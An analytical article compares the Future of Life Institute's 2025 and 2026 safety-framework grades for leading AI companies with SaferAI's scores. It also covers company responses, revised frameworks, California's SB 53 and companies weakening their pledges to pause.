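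FLI does not explain why the panel found the trigger too high, but the most likely reason is the phrase "uniquely enable". If a new Meta model could run the ransom attack unaided, but a rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the attack and continue developing the model. Stelling and colleagues similarly criticize Meta for defining the risk relative to what already exists rather than by the harm itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have comparable clauses. Anthropic, for example, might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without them. The panel's objection would apply to these clauses too, although FLI does not report that anyone raised it against them.

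A high trigger is especially risky for a company that publishes model weights, as Meta has done. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and Meta cannot take the model back. The Index advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already written in July 2025 that the company would be "careful about what we choose to open source".

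To balance transparency against security, Meta withholds the details of how someone could carry out each scenario. This is reasonable, because a full account could serve as instructions. But security does not explain why the framework leaves out loss of control, or why Meta cannot name the leadership team that approves a release.

### How SaferAI scored the same frameworks

SaferAI's scores, in the study by Stelling and colleagues, are a useful check on the panel because each comes with an explanation. The table compares them with the panel's averages, which are out of 4.3.

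| Company | Panel | SaferAI overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.65 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 2.55 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.45 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Meta | 1.62 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| xAI | 1.50 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

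The panel and SaferAI both put Anthropic narrowly ahead of OpenAI and xAI last of the five companies. They also found many of the same faults, including vague thresholds and weak independent oversight. SaferAI's percentages look much worse than a C+ because its benchmark comes from older high-risk industries. Still, a company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from the twelve published frameworks would score 54%, so competitors already use remedies for many of the faults.

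SaferAI and the panel disagree mainly about Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts it 13 points behind OpenAI and one point behind Meta, a gap too small to mean much. The panel put it almost level with OpenAI and far ahead of Meta.

Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes firmer commitments on risk modelling and monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind more often uses phrases such as "if deemed necessary". They gave Meta 75% for describing the outcomes it will not accept and Google DeepMind 10%. They also suggest that FLI ranks Google DeepMind higher because it considers other evidence, such as safety research and model cards. This explanation fits the overall Index better than this domain, where reviewers were grading the frameworks, but the sheet's few facts about practice were also more favourable to Google DeepMind than to Meta.

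The two methods also reward different things. SaferAI checks whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is a good one, and it acknowledges that a company can score well with thresholds that are too high. The panel criticized Meta for setting its thresholds too high, and seems to have given Google DeepMind a lot of credit for covering more risks, even where the company promised little about them. Google DeepMind's framework is probably a better guide to what could go wrong, though it is easier to hold Meta to what its framework promises.

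SaferAI's scores also cast doubt on how much version 3.0 improved Google DeepMind's framework. Even with the new manipulation risk taken into account, the 20% score is no higher than the one SaferAI gave the company in mid-2025, under version 2.0. Google DeepMind also came no closer to OpenAI in SaferAI's scores, whereas the panel moved it from half a letter grade behind OpenAI to almost level.

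## How did the companies respond, and what happened to the grades afterwards?

None of the companies that gave statements to the press in December 2025 used them to answer the panel's criticisms of their frameworks. By June 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published revised frameworks that addressed some of those criticisms, but Anthropic and Meta had also weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. In the July 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic rose to a B- in this domain and Meta to a C-, while Google DeepMind and xAI fell.

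### Survey answers and press statements

The press release for the Winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), announced that five leading companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time". This can only be true if it means that the number of participants had never before reached five, because OpenAI and Z.ai had already answered the survey for the July 2025 edition. xAI seems to have done so too, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that xAI "failed to submit for the first time since the first edition". At most two of the five, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, were new.

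Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that FLI's Max Tegmark took the replies as a sign that the industry was taking the Index more seriously. Meta was then the only American company that did not answer. In 2026 Meta answered and xAI did not, so five companies again replied, this time out of nine because FLI had added the French developer Mistral. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not answer either time, and Mistral did not answer in 2026.

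In this domain, the 2026 survey mainly gave reviewers information about the companies' safety teams. Z.ai had reported 20 to 30 staff in 2025. In 2026 it listed a single team of "10+" working on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The two figures may not cover the same staff.

Reporters got short replies from three of the eight companies in December 2025:

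- **OpenAI** told Davies (2025), in *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*, that it tests its models rigorously, including with independent experts. It added: "We share our safety frameworks, evaluations, and research to help advance industry standards".
- **Google DeepMind** told the same reporter that its Frontier Safety Framework "outlines specific protocols for identifying and mitigating severe risks".
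- **xAI** sent Reuters the words "Legacy media lies", apparently as an automated response, according to Kachwala (2025), in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*.

Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not immediately reply to Reuters, and Davies had not heard from any of them either. The Independent's *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study* also includes no statement from them. Their silence means little, because a company that misses a reporter's deadline has not necessarily refused to comment.

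Google DeepMind came closest to addressing its framework grade, but its statement only described the framework's purpose. The panel had wanted to know which of the company's councils could halt a release, and the statement does not cover this. OpenAI mentioned its framework in passing.

Mistral gave a more substantial reply in July 2026, after receiving its first grades. It told Axios that the Index penalises open-source efforts, because businesses that download its models decide how to deploy them and can add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable objection to grading Mistral on controls that its customers run, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, which it agreed to produce when it signed the Seoul commitments. A company can write a framework for open models, as Meta did. Meta's framework requires safeguards on a downloadable model to withstand attackers who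 retrain it.

### What the companies changed

Meta made the largest changes. Its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated April 2026, adds loss of control to the risks it covers. It names the Chief AI Officer as the person who approves releases, while the old framework mentioned only an unnamed leadership team. It also sets a measurable test for some cyber risks, in which Meta runs each model on simple hacking challenges. A model that scores below a fixed level counts as "moderate or lower" risk, and one that scores higher goes on to harder challenges.

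These changes partly address three of the panel's complaints about Meta. Meta still does not disclose test thresholds for chemical and biological risks, describe an audit, or say whether its board can stop a release.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and, by March, had added a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The new framework covers all four risks that the EU code requires, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which the Responsible Scaling Policy leaves out. The omission of cyber offence matters because, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's thresholds for that kind of ability are in the new framework.

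The rewritten policy also requires a public risk report every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model above Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. This partly answers the panel's call for more outside oversight. The policy still defines most of its thresholds in words rather than numbers.

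Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, is a smaller revision. It adds a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe, and replaces the exploratory levels for instrumental reasoning with one for stealth and situational awareness (roughly, a model's ability to evade oversight and understand its own circumstances). It still does not name a decision-maker or describe an audit.

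FLI writes that all five Western companies with frameworks "published and updated fuller frameworks", but its grading sheet does not support this for OpenAI and xAI. The sheet lists the same versions that the Winter panel graded, OpenAI's from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025.

The three Chinese companies still had no published framework when FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two years after Z.ai had promised one in Seoul. All three had signed a set of general safety commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under a government ministry. The commitments include defining "realistic safety risk baselines" and appointing a leader responsible for safety, but they do not set a danger level at which a particular company would act.

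### Did the Index cause these changes?

New laws are a more likely cause. FLI itself connects the updates to approaching compliance deadlines in the US and the EU. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must comply with the framework that the law makes it publish. The framework must describe:

- the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities;
- how it applies safeguards;
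- how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- the internal governance that makes sure all this happens.

The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

Some of the new text closely follows SB 53. Anthropic's compliance framework defines large-scale harm using the law's figures: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Meta promises a way for staff to report "any specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which is almost the exact wording of the law's whistleblower protections.

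The evidence that the Index had an effect is much weaker. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he leads the organisation that runs it. The improvement he cited to Kulp, Google's openness about its whistleblower policy, falls under a different domain from Safety Frameworks. The Index may have influenced the people who drafted the new frameworks, but no company credits it in the statements above.

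SB 53 also leaves the panel's main complaint unresolved. It requires companies to describe their thresholds, but the provisions that FLI quotes do not require numbers or set an acceptable level of risk. Because a company must comply with whatever it publishes, the law also makes it riskier to publish strict promises. New York's RAISE Act contains similar provisions. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an independent audit every year, which none of the five published frameworks fully provides for. California is still deciding how to implement its law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the US and abroad.

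### The weakened pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

| Company | Earlier promise | Position in June 2026 | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay release whenever safety procedures fall behind | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead | February 2026 |
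| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards | Halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards; may relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | No commitment | By September 2025 |
| Meta | Stop development at Critical; do not release at High | Continue development or release with mitigations | April 2026 |

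Only Anthropic and Meta made their changes after the Winter 2025 grades. OpenAI's weaker promise was already in the document that both 2025 panels graded, and Google DeepMind had dropped its promise by version 3.0 of its framework, which the Winter panel gave a C+. FLI's 2026 headline finding, that industry leaders "are retreating from prior commitments", therefore combines two recent changes with two older ones that earlier editions had not emphasised.

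Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so strong safeguards at one company could be counterproductive if its competitors don't adopt similar ones. If Anthropic stopped developing models and less careful companies did not, the most capable models would come from those companies, and the world might be no safer. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take itself from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry.

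The argument has some force, but every leading developer can use it. If two companies are level and each promises to delay only while it has a significant lead, neither has to delay, however dangerous their models are. Under Anthropic's wording, the company also judges for itself whether it is ahead. However, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision to proceed if it rests largely on a comparison with competitors' risks.

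OpenAI's exception has more conditions. OpenAI may relax its requirements only if doing so does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The Winter panel thought Meta set its trigger for action too high, and Meta's new framework lowers it. A model can now reach the Critical level if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas before it had to "uniquely enable" one. But reaching that level no longer means Meta stops development.

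In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. FLI points out that this support depends on several companies, including in the US and China, stopping together under verifiable terms. The statements do not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide. They do not replace the earlier promises, which a company could keep on its own.

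### The Summer 2026 grades

FLI's 2026 panel gave these grades for safety frameworks:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Framework since Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Rewritten, and a second one added |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Same |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Revised |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Rewritten |
| xAI | D+ | D | Same |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | None |
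| DeepSeek | F | F | None |
| Mistral | Not included | F | None |

These grades are easier to compare with the Winter grades than the Winter grades were with those from the edition before. The grading scale and the four indicators stayed the same, and six of the seven panellists had also served on the Winter panel. Some of the evidence was new, though, including the state laws and the general commitments that companies without frameworks had signed.

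Anthropic's rise may be very small. The Winter edition's rule for converting averages into letters also fits all nine overall scores in the 2026 edition, so a B- means an average of at least 2.70. Anthropic averaged 2.65 in Winter, so an increase of 0.05 would have been enough for a B-.

It is still surprising that Anthropic's grade rose at all, given the criticism of its pause pledge. The Future of Life Institute's summary attributes to "reviewers" the view that retreats from such pledges have "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Axios attributes it to the panel. But the chapter on this domain shows that one reviewer wrote this about Anthropic in particular. Other reviewers may have agreed, but if only one gave a low mark, the effect on the average would have been limited.

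The grading scale also favoured Anthropic because it rewards completeness and clarity, regardless of whether a company's promises have become stricter or looser. Anthropic had written much more about its risks and added outside review of some reports. According to FLI, reviewers judged its framework the most detailed and gave it credit for the outside review. A reviewer could, without contradiction, give it a higher mark for completeness and still regret the loss of the pause pledge. FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse that change.

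Google DeepMind's average fell by at least 0.15, which is harder to explain because version 3.1 added detail. Reviewers complained that the company had voided its earlier pause commitments and had no clear decision-making authority and no audit. All of this was already true in November, so they probably gave these faults more weight the second time.

xAI's average fell by at least 0.2 for a framework that had not changed. Reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no person or body had the authority to enforce them. Meta and xAI had been only 0.12 apart in Winter, and the gap is now more than 0.4. Meta's new framework is the most obvious reason for Meta's side of that gap, and reviewers praised its "strong threat modeling".

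Alibaba Cloud moved from an F to a D- without publishing a framework. FLI reports that reviewers raised its grade and Z.ai's slightly because both companies have dedicated safety teams. FLI also says that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the regulation they work under. One reviewer dismissed the general commitments that the Chinese companies and Mistral had signed as "generic and used only as a reference". DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F.
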